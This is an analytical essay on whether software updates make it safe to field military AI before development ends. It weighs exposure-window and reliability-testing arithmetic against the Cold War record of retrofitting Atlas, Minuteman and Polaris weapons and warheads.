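# Whether software updates make it safe to field military AI before development is finished

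## Concurrency, software updates and the argument that joins them

Concurrency is the practice of building a weapon in quantity and fielding it with operational units while engineers are still developing and testing it. The alternative is to finish designing and testing the weapon before starting production. Concurrency can save years, but its drawback is that tests keep finding defects after production has begun, and someone then has to repair weapons that units already hold. In American missile programs of the Cold War, this meant expensive physical work on deployed missiles. Much of what a weapon does now depends on software, which its makers can change without touching the hardware. Some people now argue that this has mostly removed the drawback, because developers can field a system early, watch how it performs and send out corrections. They apply the argument above all to artificial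 intelligence (AI), which is easy to replace and hard to test completely in advance.

The Pentagon has had no standard measure of the overlap. The Congressional Budget Office, in *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (1988), based one on operational testing, meaning tests by typical users under realistic conditions, as distinct from the developer's own tests. Its analysts asked how much of the first round of that testing still lay ahead on the day the Pentagon approved production:

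C = 100 × (t₂ − p) / (t₂ − t₁)

Here t₁ and t₂ are the start and end of testing, and p is the date of approval. If the tests run for 24 months and approval comes after six months, 18 months of testing remain and concurrency is 75 percent. The Patriot air defense missile scored 83 percent and the F/A-18 fighter scored zero.

### Why governments accept the overlap

The usual reason for concurrency is urgency. The B-1B bomber entered production about three years before its developmental tests were due to end, because officials wanted to quickly close what they saw as a gap in American nuclear strength. Today the urgency comes from competition with China. In *Delegate to Innovate*, Clare (2026) writes that the United States takes roughly twice as long as China to field new military capabilities, and holds up the Cold War missile and submarine programs, which delivered in five years, as the model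 to return to. Pentagon directives of November 2025 tie program managers' tenure and incentives to delivering on time. GovConWire (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, wants to cut the time to deliver AI from two or three years to a few months, under an AI strategy that the department issued in January 2026.

A compressed program also keeps a skilled workforce together and reduces the overhead on each weapon. The Lexington Institute, a think tank, adds that early production exposes manufacturing problems while designers can still act on them, and lets workers keep improving their technique. The Congressional Budget Office also listed some self-interested motives: managers like to be in post when their weapon arrives, and contractors like the government to commit production money sooner.

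Concurrency can fail completely, as it did when the Army bought 146 DIVAD anti-aircraft guns before tests raised enough doubts about the weapon for the Pentagon to cancel it in 1985. The F-35 fighter fared better, but its combat simulator, which testers needed for scenarios too dangerous or expensive to fly, became usable only after factories had built more than 1,000 aircraft. Schmidt and Guertin (2026) write in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* that the faults found in operational testing were correctable, but that correcting them so late cost more and left units with greater risk in the early years.

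Concurrency does not reliably ruin a program, though. Across 14 weapons from the 1970s, the budget office found a correlation of 0.38 between concurrency and cost growth, which accounts for about 14 percent of the variation, and almost no correlation between concurrency and delay. But the sample included only weapons that reached the field, which excluded cancelled ones like DIVAD, and cost growth is a poor measure of how defects affected the people who relied on the weapons.

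### A valve, a rule and a model

A retrofit is a physical change to weapons already delivered, to remove a defect or bring them up to standard. If 200 missiles contain a valve that sticks in cold weather, engineers have to design a better one, a factory has to make 200, and technicians have to fit them one missile at a time, with each missile out of service while they work. This is slow, but anybody can test the new valve by putting it in a freezer and seeing whether it opens.

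An update is any change to the software, data or model of a fielded system. Suppose a programmer writes a rule that sends a drone home when its battery falls to 20 percent, and the drone crashes short of base in a strong headwind. The programmer adds wind speed to the calculation and sends the new version to every drone at almost no cost per copy. A colleague can read the new rule and reason about what it will do. Even so, the update may stop a drone with a faulty wind sensor from taking off. A fault that an update introduces into something that worked before is called a regression.

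A learned model is software whose behavior comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The South Korean Cheongeom anti-tank missile contains one, trained on more than 800,000 frames of target imagery, that can lock on to a fixed target without the operator. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) calculate that this many frames would make less than ten hours of film, and they doubt that this is enough for a weapon that kills the people inside its targets. If such a model mistook a tractor for a tank, a programmer could not correct the line of code about tractors, because there isn't one. Engineers would have to collect and label pictures of tractors, retrain the model and test it again. Retraining changes many of the model's internal numbers at once, so the new version may do worse on something unrelated to tractors.

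A software update may also fix less than its makers suppose. *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (Chang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated driving system involved in a fatal crash with a parked fire truck in 2023. Reports of fire truck crashes then stopped, and the paper infers that the developer had patched that scenario. In 2025 the same system failed, in a potentially fatal way, around a parked school bus with its lights on, which to a human driver is nearly the same situation. Because the patch is inferred from an absence of reports, the case illustrates the problem but does not prove it.

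### The case for updating

Ellen Lord, a former under secretary of defense for acquisition, and Dan Patt, formerly of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, have made the fullest case. They argue in *Compiling Advantage* that software is easy to change while programmers are working on it but fixed once it is compiled and deployed, and that the Pentagon mostly buys it in the fixed form. Their main example is the F-35, whose core software arrives in large blocks that take years to plan, test and deliver. Enemies adapt in the meantime. Excalibur, a precision artillery shell, had an efficiency of 70 percent when Ukraine first fired it, but only 6 percent six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming. Lord and Patt also report that Ukrainian drone units with their own programmers reach about 50 percent, while units that must send each request back to a manufacturer struggle to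 reach 20 percent.

*Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt* (Patt, 2024), testimony to Congress, credits these figures to Jack Watling, a land warfare specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London. The figures are rough, since neither text defines efficiency, and a unit good enough to have its own programmers may also be better in other ways. The shell figures show how fast an unchanged weapon can lose effectiveness, but they do not show an update restoring it.

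Still, it is hard to dispute that people also die when a system isn't updated. A shell that misses leaves the enemy gun firing at the soldiers who called for the shot. Such deaths are easy to overlook because no update caused them. Lord and Patt therefore treat refusing to update as a decision with its own risks, which somebody should weigh against those of the new version.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has made the same argument about AI in particular. Older command software changed every couple of years, which left time for several stages of testing. AI updates may come in "hours and days, not months and years", he told an audience in April 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. Without updates, he said, the software becomes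 outdated, the adversary corrupts it, and it becomes "worse than not having AI in the first place". He wondered whether combat units should have their own qualified AI testers, since a central test facility may be too slow during a war.

At the same event, Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security gave an example that helps the proponents in another way. DARPA's dogfighting program had beaten a human pilot in simulation. When it flew a real aircraft with a test pilot aboard as a safeguard, the pilots switched it off because of the same novel maneuvers that had excited its developers. More months in the simulator might never have revealed this problem. If some faults appear only in real use, waiting until a system is finished may mean never fielding it. But the test aircraft had a pilot ready to take over, and a fielded weapon may have nobody in that position.

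Methods for updating software quickly are also improving. In fiscal year 2023 the US Navy wirelessly installed software from a major program on a ship for the first time, without bringing the ship to a depot, and sent an update weeks later. Two Navy Department leaders wrote in Breaking Defense that the Navy has since extended the method to radar, sonar and weapons. Approval can be faster too. Lord and Patt point to a Pentagon official who typically authorizes software in six weeks instead of the usual 12 months. Updates can be both fast and careful. The National Academies found that agility and assurance in software depend on many of the same practices, such as testing early, when errors are easiest to fix.

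Some of the enthusiasm comes from people with a commercial interest. *Commission on Software-Defined Warfare Final Report* (McNamara, Modigliani and Nurkin, 2025) urges the Pentagon to build its forces around continuously updated software. The commission behind it included Lord and Shanahan, along with executives of Lockheed Martin, Helsing and Scale AI. That is a reason to check the claims against other evidence, but not to dismiss them.

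### From updating to early fielding

The claim that fielded software needs frequent updates does not imply that frequent updates make it safe to field software early. The leading advocates are careful about the second claim. Shanahan warned in the same talk that rushing AI into the field for fear of losing to China is "risky", because systems will turn out not to work as intended. Aerospace America reported that Nicolas Chaillan, as the Air Force's chief software officer, wanted to replace block upgrades with small, frequent ones, but excluded the control of aircraft and the safeguarding of nuclear weapons from the change. Schmidt and Guertin, both former heads of the Pentagon's operational test office, welcome weapons that can change through code instead of costly hardware redesign, but warn that a culture of "field it fast and fix it later" significantly raises operational and safety risk.

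For the second claim to be true of a given failure, five conditions must all hold:

1. Somebody notices the failure and traces its cause.
2. Engineers can make a change that removes it.
3. The change adds no failure as bad as the one it removes.
4. The change reaches the affected weapons in time.
5. The harm done before then is harm that people can bear.

The list is demanding because the conditions compound. If 90 percent of the failures that reach each of the first four steps get through it, only about 66 percent of all failures (0.9 to the fourth power) end in a good fix that arrives in time. That figure does not account for the harm done before the fix.

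Remaining failures get harder to notice as a system improves. Chang and colleagues model a system with M undiscovered failure scenarios, one of which comes up at random in each round of use. If engineers patch only the failures they see, and each patch works with probability q, the expected number of rounds needed to fix everything is (M/q) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M). With 100 scenarios and patches that never fail, that is about 519 rounds. The first 50 scenarios take about 69 of those rounds, and the last one alone takes 100. Fixing a real system would probably take longer, since the model makes every scenario equally likely and leaves out any regressions caused by retraining.

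Testing an update thoroughly enough to avoid regressions also delays it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends testing every new version against past failures, releasing it to a few users first and returning to the old version if problems appear, but acknowledges that stronger checks delay useful updates. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) observes that a military system that must be recertified from scratch after every patch cannot keep up with weekly changes. To shorten the wait and also lower the risk of a bad update, a force needs better tools and more testers.

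How much harm is tolerable depends on what the software does, which is why Wood and colleagues object to grouping it all as "military AI". A model that predicts when an engine needs service can be wrong for a few days before it is corrected and waste only some spare parts, whereas one false positive from a model that recommends targets can lead to a strike on the wrong people. Missile programs, aircraft accidents, automated cars, laboratory experiments and combat each provide evidence on only some of the five conditions, and success on one condition does not show that the others are met.

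Critics of early fielding raise three objections. First, learned behavior fails in ways that nobody can predict, so engineers may not foresee a failure or know whether they have removed its cause. Second, updates introduce faults of their own, and a fleet that receives many updates runs that risk many times. Third, an update cannot bring back someone whom an earlier version wrongly killed.

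## Theory: how much harm a later fix can prevent

Most software failures kill nobody. If the program that shows a drone's video crashes and has to be restarted, the operator loses two minutes. If a radar would miss a certain kind of missile, but engineers find the fault in the logs and fix it before anyone fires one, the fault does no harm. These failures are recoverable. A failure is irreversible if no later correction can undo its harm, such as a wrongful killing or the loss of a defended site. The same fault can cause either kind of failure, depending on what happens before it is fixed. In Saudi Arabia in 1991, a software fault kept a Patriot air-defense system from tracking a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers, and the corrected software arrived the next day.

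Some errors fall in between, because they are easy to reverse but provoke a response that isn't. Suppose an automated air defense battery mistakes a neighboring country's patrol aircraft for an attacker and points its targeting radar at it. The crew switches the radar off within a minute and nobody is hurt. But a pilot who detects a targeting radar may expect a missile and fire first. If each such error has a 5 percent chance of drawing fire, 20 errors have a 64 percent chance of drawing fire at least once. The error has to be corrected before the pilot reacts, which is too soon for any software team to fix it.

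### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time from a defect's first use in the field until the fix is working on every affected system. It gives a simple estimate of the harm:

expected irreversible failures = weapons × uses per day × failure probability per use × days in the exposure window

The window is the total time it takes to detect the defect, write and test a fix, and deliver it.

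Suppose an army fields 1,000 weapons and fires each of them twice a day, and a defect sends one shot in 2,000 at the wrong target. That makes one wrongful engagement a day. If the army takes 5 days to detect the problem, 5 to write and test a fix and 10 to deliver it, it should expect 20 wrongful engagements. This total assumes that every weapon stays defective until the last one has the fix. If the fix reached 100 weapons a day, the total would be about 15. Instant delivery would still leave 10, because the weapons keep firing while the army detects the problem and prepares the fix. Wireless updating can therefore prevent at most half of the harm in this example, and a smaller share if detection takes longer. It could easily take longer, since somebody has to find out that the people killed were not the enemy.

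Aviation regulators use a formula of the same form. The formula in the US Federal Aviation Administration's draft *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* multiplies how often a fault occurs by the hours flown, the number of airplanes, the days at risk, the chance that the fault leads to an unsafe outcome, and the deaths expected if it does. The agency's engineers separately calculate the risk to passengers while a correction is under way. They also use the formula to find how many days they have before the expected deaths reach a limit, which is three for an airplane carrying 150 people or more. At one death per wrongful engagement, the army in the example would reach that limit in three days.

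The handbook's basic version assumes a constant failure rate. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) explains that this means parts fail at random, regardless of age. Software doesn't age, but its failures depend on what it encounters, and in war the enemy has some control over that. An enemy who learns which decoy fools the weapon can raise the failure rate by using that decoy more often.

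A fix may also replace the old defect with a new one. If 15 percent of fixes do this, and each new defect is equally harmful and takes another 20 days to detect and correct, the expected total is 20 + 3 + 0.45 and so on, or 20 ÷ 0.85, which is about 23.5 days. The 15 percent is an assumption; field studies of software provide measured rates.

Delivery time affects how long engineers should spend on testing. Suppose they halve the 5 days of writing and testing, and the share of bad fixes doubles to 30 percent. With 10-day delivery, the total rises from 23.5 to 25 days (17.5 ÷ 0.7), so rushing does harm. With instant delivery, it falls from 11.8 to 10.7 days, so rushing helps slightly. A bad fix does less harm when the next one can follow quickly, which supports the case for faster updates. But the calculation assumes that the new defect is no worse than the old one, which is not guaranteed.

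The army could also stop using the weapon as soon as it detects the problem. The total then falls to 5, however long the fix takes, so suspending use prevents more harm here than instant delivery does. But the army also gives up 30,000 uses (2,000 a day for 15 days), some of which would have protected somebody. If a wrongful death counts the same as a death that the weapon could have prevented, suspension is worth it only when fewer than one use in 2,000 would have saved a life. The army should probably keep using a battery that shoots down missiles over a city every night and suspend a drone that hunts for trucks. Many people think killing a bystander is worse than failing to stop an enemy from doing so, and they would suspend use more readily.

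### The case for fixing in service

The mathematics of repair gives some support to proponents of early fielding. *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* (Bishop, 2013) starts from the fact that a defect causes only one failure, however large the fleet, if engineers remove it everywhere after that failure. If each failure instead leads to a successful fix with probability p, and the whole fleet stays grounded until the attempt is over, one defect causes 1/p failures on average over the life of the fleet, and N defects cause at most N/p. These totals don't depend on the failure rate. A defect that would cause a failure every day causes no more failures in total than one that would cause a failure every year, because engineers catch it sooner.

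Bishop applies this to an imaginary aircraft component. Ten new units enter service each month, each with one dangerous fault that causes a failure once in 10,000 hours, and only one failure in ten leads to a successful fix. The expected total is 10 failures if operators ground the fleet after each one, or 21 if they keep flying during three-month repairs. Because the aircraft has standby systems and a pilot, only one failure in 1,000 causes an accident, so even 21 failures would mean about 0.02 expected accidents. Five years of flying without any fixes would lead to about 1.6 accidents.

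A weapon may not have these advantages. If nothing stops its errors from reaching a victim, 10 to 21 failures mean 10 to 21 wrongful engagements. The aircraft fleet also has fewer than 70 units in service after almost seven months, so a slow repair of an early fault does little harm. If an army fields 1,000 weapons at once, all of them are exposed while it waits for a repair. The calculation also assumes that fixes add no new faults, and it averages the risk over the life of the fleet, although the earliest users face more than the average. Bishop acknowledged that regulators did not accept arguments of this kind.

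### Reliability growth

Since the early 1970s, researchers have used reliability growth models to describe how software improves as programmers fix it. They record the times between failures, fit a curve to them, and use the curve to estimate the program's current and future reliability. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives data from one experiment. After programmers had removed one bug, the program failed on 98 percent of its inputs. After three it failed on 0.26 percent, and after six on 0.08 percent. A line fitted to these results predicts that the next bug would appear about once in 16,000 inputs. Repair works very well for a system that starts out unreliable and needs only to become fairly reliable.

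The gains from fixing faults then shrink. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, followed a command and control system through 130 failures. Between the 40th and the 130th, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units of running time, while the total running time grew almost twelvefold. Faults that often cause failures show up and get fixed early, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

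A fleet of 5,000 copies running continuously would encounter each of those rare faults about once a year. Engineers would then learn of faults that no test program could find, but only through failures in the field. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the failures are recoverable, as they usually are for engine maintenance software.

The models also rest on assumptions that may not hold for a weapon. Future use has to resemble the use that produced the data, and most of the models assume that every fix is perfect or that the bad ones average out. Littlewood and Strigini object that in a safety-critical system the harm from one bad fix has no upper limit. They also cite evidence that some large programs eventually reach a point where the next fix is as likely to make things worse as better. Machine learning systems may reach that point sooner. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future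 safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) warn that repairs to such systems may make the failure probability rise and fall with no clear downward trend, though they offer no measurements.

### What testing can establish

If people die when a weapon is fixed only after it fails, the obvious alternative is to test it enough before fielding it. When a system fails with probability p on each use, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/p, a result statisticians call the rule of three. To show with 95 percent confidence that a weapon fails less than once in 2,000 uses, testers therefore need about 6,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 9,500 in all.

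An army could probably run 6,000 trials, but even if none failed, they could not rule out a failure rate just under one in 2,000. The fleet in the example fires 2,000 times a day, so that rate would still mean almost one wrongful engagement a day. To show that the fleet will have fewer than one a year, testers would need about 2.2 million trials without a failure. A larger fleet would need even more trials to give the same assurance.

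Cars pose the same problem on a larger scale. American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles, and Bishop and colleagues cite a calculation that an automated car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 percent confidence that it does no worse. Aircraft would need even more testing. Butler and Finelli consider a flight control system whose chance of failing on a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. At that limit, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

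Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a system has run for a period t without failing. If the observer knew nothing about the system beforehand, the chance that it runs for a further period s without failing is t/(t + s). After one month without a failure, the chance of a second such month is one in two, and the chance of ten more is one in eleven. Good reasons for trusting the system beforehand would improve these odds, but then most of the confidence would come from those reasons.

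It may still be possible to test a weapon adequately. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than civilian ones, because protection from the enemy requires sophisticated technology, which conflicts with the simple designs needed to protect against the system's own faults. A failure rate of one in 100,000 uses would be unacceptable in an airliner's controls, but a weapon with that rate might still perform far better than a frightened soldier.

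Simulation helps too. Butler and Finelli calculate that testers could check a system against even the one-in-a-billion standard within weeks, if it received only one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second. At a tenth of a second per picture, a target recognition model could process 2.2 million pictures in less than three days. But somebody has to know the right answer for each picture, and the pictures have to match what the weapon will see in the field and how often it will see each thing. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody could use test results from one environment to predict a program's reliability in another, and wars still produce conditions that nobody photographed in advance.

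### How much of the evidence still counts after an update

Suppose the weapon passes its 6,000 trials and then receives an update. Statistical methods generally assume a constant failure probability, so they treat any change to the system or its surroundings as invalidating the earlier evidence (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022, *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*). On that view, each update needs another 6,000 trials without a failure. For systems built on language models, even an update that leaves the model unchanged may count as a change. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists the model's instructions, its filters and the documents it retrieves among the things an assessment covers.

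Discarding all the old evidence seems wasteful when the new version is mostly the same as the old one. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) give partial credit for old evidence, using the example of an automated car that has driven through a winter and now faces a summer. If the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 clean winter scenarios count for about 120 summer ones. This credit levels off, so a much longer winter would add little. However, the car's software stays the same in the example, and they leave updates to future work. Less of the evidence could well carry over after an update, because an update changes the system being tested.

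In some of the cases that Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues examine, more good evidence about the old version eventually reduces the confidence that an assessor can justify in the new one. Suppose an assessor knows only that new versions are usually safer than old ones, and then learns that this old version was exceptionally safe. The new version is then more likely to be an exception to that pattern.

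They avoid this result when the assessor has reason to believe that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, no matter how safe the old one was. Their main example is adding an independent safety monitor to an otherwise unchanged system, so that the new version can fail only where the old one would have failed. Even then, a perfect record for the old version cannot raise the guaranteed confidence above the assessor's confidence that the change did not make the system less safe. If 15 percent of fixes make a system less safe, an assessor who has not yet tested the new version can guarantee at most 85 percent confidence.

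Some updates therefore need much less testing than others. A rule that stops a weapon from firing inside a certain area can prevent wrongful engagements but cannot cause new ones, provided that programmers install it correctly and it does not change the rest of the software. Testers still have to check whether it stops the weapon from firing at a real attacker. A retrained model may cause new wrongful engagements, because improving it on some targets can make it worse on others. A sensible force might therefore issue the restriction within hours but spend weeks testing the retrained model.

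Cautious use can also build up evidence of safety. Bishop and colleagues calculate how fast a fleet can grow based on its own accident-free record. In one example, the assessor is 92 percent confident at the start that the vehicles have no dangerous fault, and wants 95 percent confidence that no accident will happen. Each month that a vehicle runs without an accident then justifies five more months of use. Five vehicles that run for two years without an accident justify another 600 vehicle-months, enough for the same five to run for ten more years. If a factory starts adding ten vehicles a month, the fleet uses up the 600 in about ten months. The method assumes that the vehicles don't change, so every update casts doubt on the accumulated record unless developers can show that the update does no harm.

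A staged rollout, which sends an update to a small part of the fleet first, uses the same idea. If the army sends its fix to 50 of the 1,000 weapons and the fix contains an equally bad defect, those 50 will have one wrongful engagement every 20 days on average. This limits the damage from a bad update, but in the same 20 days the other 950 weapons, which still run the old version, will have about 19 wrongful engagements. Delaying an update for most of the fleet therefore does more harm when the old version is killing the wrong people than when it works and the update only improves it.

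### The same fault in every weapon

Software faults are in a program from the beginning and every copy has them, so two weapons with the same software will make the same mistake when they receive the same input. Valves, by contrast, wear out at different times, so a missile force that loses one missile to a sticking valve still has most of the others. Suppose four launchers protect a base and each has a one in ten chance of missing an incoming missile. If their failures are independent, all four will miss in one of every 10,000 attacks on average. If they always miss together because of a flaw in how their shared software tracks a certain missile, all four will miss in one of every ten.

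Common faults also make the average in the exposure-window formula misleading. In the example, failures arrived at about one a day, and the army had time to notice them. A defect could instead do nothing until a rare condition occurs, on one day in 2,000, and then make every shot go wrong. The long-run average would still be one failure a day, but the army would see none for about five and a half years and then 2,000 in a single day. An update sent that evening would prevent a repeat, but nearly all the harm would already have been done. In peacetime the condition might be an odd date or an unusual weather pattern, but in war the enemy would look for such a condition and wait to use it.

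Engineers have tried to solve this by having separate teams write different programs for the same task. Butler and Finelli give the example of a system that takes the majority answer from three programs, each of which fails once in a million runs. The system fails only when at least two programs are wrong at once, which would happen about three times in a trillion runs if the programs failed independently.

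Their failures are not independent, however. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, still finds clear evidence that several versions are somewhat more reliable than one. Learned models that different companies train on similar pictures could easily share blind spots in the same way. Each additional version also needs its own fixes and tests, which makes it harder to update the whole force quickly.

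## The missile-era record of fixing weapons after deployment

In the late 1950s, Soviet progress in space persuaded American leaders to build missiles before engineers had finished testing them. Thor, an intermediate-range missile, entered development in December 1955 and became operational in June 1959, according to the Congressional Budget Office. The longer-range missiles that followed were also rushed, and some had serious defects. Their histories show how long a fielded weapon can stay defective when every repair requires physical work.

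### Atlas and Titan

The Air Force fielded Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile, knowing it was unreliable. In spring 1959, three D-model missiles in a row exploded within three minutes of launch, according to the National Park Service's *Atlas ICBM*. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports five explosions in a row, the last of them six months before the missile was due to enter service. A test on July 28 succeeded, and on October 31 the Air Force deployed a squadron with three missiles in California.

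Making the Atlas missile reliable took almost two more years. A drive called Golden Ram began in November 1960 and ended in August 1961, only after crews had achieved five successful launches in a row, the last two without the manufacturer's help, according to the San Diego Air & Space Museum's *Operational Readiness Brief Deployment Then Stand Down*. Five straight successes are weak evidence of reliability. A missile that works 55 percent of the time will pass such a test about once in 20 attempts, so at 95 percent confidence, the failure rate could still have been up to 45 percent. Even that limit is too favorable, because the drive continued until the crews succeeded five times in a row. Atlas did become fairly dependable. By 2004, 477 of 576 launches had succeeded, or 83 percent, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day of the Atlas*, though that total includes decades of later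 versions that launched satellites.

Atlas also had a flaw that no such drive could remove. It burned liquid oxygen, which boils away, so crews had to load it shortly before launch. Explosions during fueling destroyed four silos, according to Malmstrom Air Force Base's *The ICBM turns 60*. Titan I, which entered service in 1962, had the same problem, and its crews also had to raise it out of its silo before firing. The flaw affected every missile of both types, and the Air Force dealt with it by retiring both in 1965 in favor of Titan II, whose propellants could stay in its tanks, and Minuteman, which burned solid fuel.

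### Minuteman I

The replacements had trouble in testing too. In the early 1960s, TIME's *Defense The Lesson* reported that a Titan II had just fallen short of its intended distance and that three of the last five Minuteman tests had failed at least partly. Minuteman tests had by then produced 18 successes, four partial successes and six failures.

The Air Force put the first Minuteman I missiles on alert in October 1962. *Minuteman I Test*, an online history, gives totals of 150 missiles by July 1963, 300 by October and 450 by March 1964. At that pace, each month that a defect went unnoticed added about 37 missiles to the number that would need a retrofit.

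To prevent defects, the Minuteman program's contractor sought parts about 100 times as reliable as existing ones, according to Electronic Design's *Firms Seek Ultrareliability For Minuteman Missile Program*. Much of the guidance system had to run continuously in the silo, perhaps for years, because the missile had to be ready to launch at the first sign of an attack and its gyroscopes needed hours to warm up. Constant running wears parts out, but it also gives technicians a chance to notice when one stops working.

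Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*, describe problems found in American nuclear warheads after deployment. All three worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs such warheads. The W59, one of the warheads for Minuteman I, might have produced a nuclear explosion if its conventional explosive had gone off by accident at a single point. Scientists also worried that its yield would fall with age, because a test of an old B43 bomb had given only half the expected yield. That concern applied to seven designs in all, including the warhead on Atlas D.

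Removing the B43's safety problem took a long series of nuclear tests to develop a new version. The aging problem also required more tests, but a better maintenance schedule fixed it. The W59 received the same solutions. Miller and colleagues do not say how many W59s were affected, or for how long.

### The Polaris warhead

The W47 warhead went to sea in 1960 on the Navy's Polaris submarine missiles. Its designers had not managed to make it safe against an accidental explosion before a moratorium on nuclear testing began in 1958, so they added a mechanical safety device. A wire inside the nuclear core would prevent a nuclear explosion until a small motor pulled it out during arming. In storage, corrosion and brittleness could make the wire stick or break, which would make the warhead a dud.

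Inspectors discovered this by sampling warheads from the stockpile. In many of them the device would not finish arming, so "a large fraction" of all W47s would fail, and the number was growing as the warheads aged. Miller and colleagues give no percentage. Other accounts give half to three quarters, and an often-repeated figure is that the Navy could not rely on 75 percent of the more powerful version in 1966. A Polaris submarine carried 16 missiles, so at that rate about four of its warheads would have worked. The fix was to replace the warhead's primary, the fission bomb that sets off the rest of the weapon, with a safer design that scientists first had to prove in a nuclear test.

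In May 1962 the submarine Ethan Allen fired a Polaris missile with a live W47 warhead across the Pacific, and the warhead exploded as intended. Naval Gazing (2021), a naval history blog, calls this the only complete test ever of an American ballistic missile. But one success was weak evidence that the other warheads worked, because even if half had already been duds, one chosen at random would have worked half the time. Technicians had also modified the tested warhead beforehand, so it was not a random sample. Nor could a test in 1962 show what a few more years of corrosion would do.

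Specialists later disagreed about the lesson. *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*, another Livermore report, argues that the W47 and two other troubled warheads had not been adequately tested before they entered the stockpile. Miller and colleagues, who wanted nuclear testing to continue, reply that no warhead is ever "thoroughly tested", because each design usually gets fewer than ten nuclear tests in its lifetime. Both arguments have some merit. A few more months of testing might not have revealed slow corrosion. But the designers needed the wire only because the moratorium had stopped them from testing a safer primary, so finishing those tests before deployment would probably have avoided the defect.

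### Repairs that caused new faults

The W52, a warhead for the Army's Sergeant missile, failed because of a repair. In 1959 two accidental explosions at Los Alamos, the other main weapons laboratory, killed six people and showed that the warhead's conventional explosive was too dangerous to handle, so scientists switched to a safer one. They could not test the new design during the moratorium, and were so confident in their calculations that they did not test it immediately when the moratorium ended in 1961. The warhead entered the stockpile in April 1962. When Los Alamos finally tested it, the yield was too low to be militarily useful. Scientists redesigned it and tested it successfully within three months.

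The W68, the warhead for the later Poseidon submarine missile, had similar problems. Routine inspection showed that its explosive was decomposing and damaging the detonators, so the laboratory rebuilt every warhead with a more stable explosive. In a test, the rebuilt version gave a lower yield than expected, though still an acceptable one. The Navy had to keep up a demanding maintenance routine, and in 1987 the designers still could not explain the lower yield. Because suppliers had gone out of business, the designers had also had to change other materials during the rebuild, and any of the changes might have been responsible.

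By Miller and colleagues' count, a third of the nuclear weapon designs that entered the American stockpile after 1958 needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems. Nuclear testing identified the problem in three quarters of those cases, so inspection alone might have missed it. Experts had considered all of these weapons adequately tested when they entered service.

### Weapons that nobody fired

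Nobody ever fired these missiles except in tests. People soon notice a defect in a rifle or a radio because they use them every day, but a dud warhead looks much like a good one until somebody tries to explode it. Defects could therefore last for years in weapons that specialists inspected regularly.

The W47 warhead's defects did no harm because nobody used it in war. They could have gone unrepaired for 20 years without causing a single failure in combat. If war had come in the mid-1960s, many warheads might have failed at once, and nobody could have repaired them and tried again. The missile record is therefore good evidence of how long repairs take, but poor evidence of whether slow repairs are tolerable.

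A nuclear missile's main purpose is to deter an attack, and it can do that even when it is broken if the enemy believes it works. Soviet leaders who did not know about the corroded wires had good reason to assume that Polaris would work, so fielding it early may have been worthwhile for deterrence alone. A gun that defends a base against drones benefits much less from a false reputation, because an enemy who attacks every week will soon discover that it doesn't work.

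### The defenders' case and the 1988 study

Defenders of the missile programs point out that the United States got its missiles quickly and eventually made them reliable. They have a good case for Atlas. In the mid-1950s, Air Force policy was to restrict production for 18 to 24 months until testing was complete. Atlas took about as long to get from its first deployment to the end of Golden Ram, so starting early may not have produced a reliable missile any sooner. But it let the Air Force prepare bases and train crews in the meantime, and all 13 Atlas units were operational by Christmas 1962. The first deployment was only three missiles, so fielding them early left little to retrofit.

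Other programs went more smoothly. The Army approved production of the Pershing I missile more than two years before field testing began, and the program still met its most important goals without significant delays or cost increases. The Congressional Budget Office notes that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted Polaris and Minuteman as successes too. The board reviewed 62 programs from 1940 to 1977 and found no correlation between concurrency and meeting goals for cost, schedule and performance, but it did not publish detailed data.

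The budget office's 1988 study found a weak correlation of 0.38 between concurrency and cost growth, which may be due to chance. The study covered only 14 weapons, none of them among the missiles above. In a sample that small, a correlation at least that strong would appear almost one time in five if concurrency had no effect on cost. The correlation between concurrency and delay was only 0.12.

One weapon also strongly affects the averages. Final unit costs averaged 288 percent of plan for the four most concurrent programs, 233 percent for the middle group, and 193 percent for the least concurrent. But the top group includes the Copperhead artillery shell, at 527 percent, and without it the group's average falls to 208 percent, below the middle group's. The study is too small to show whether concurrency raises costs.

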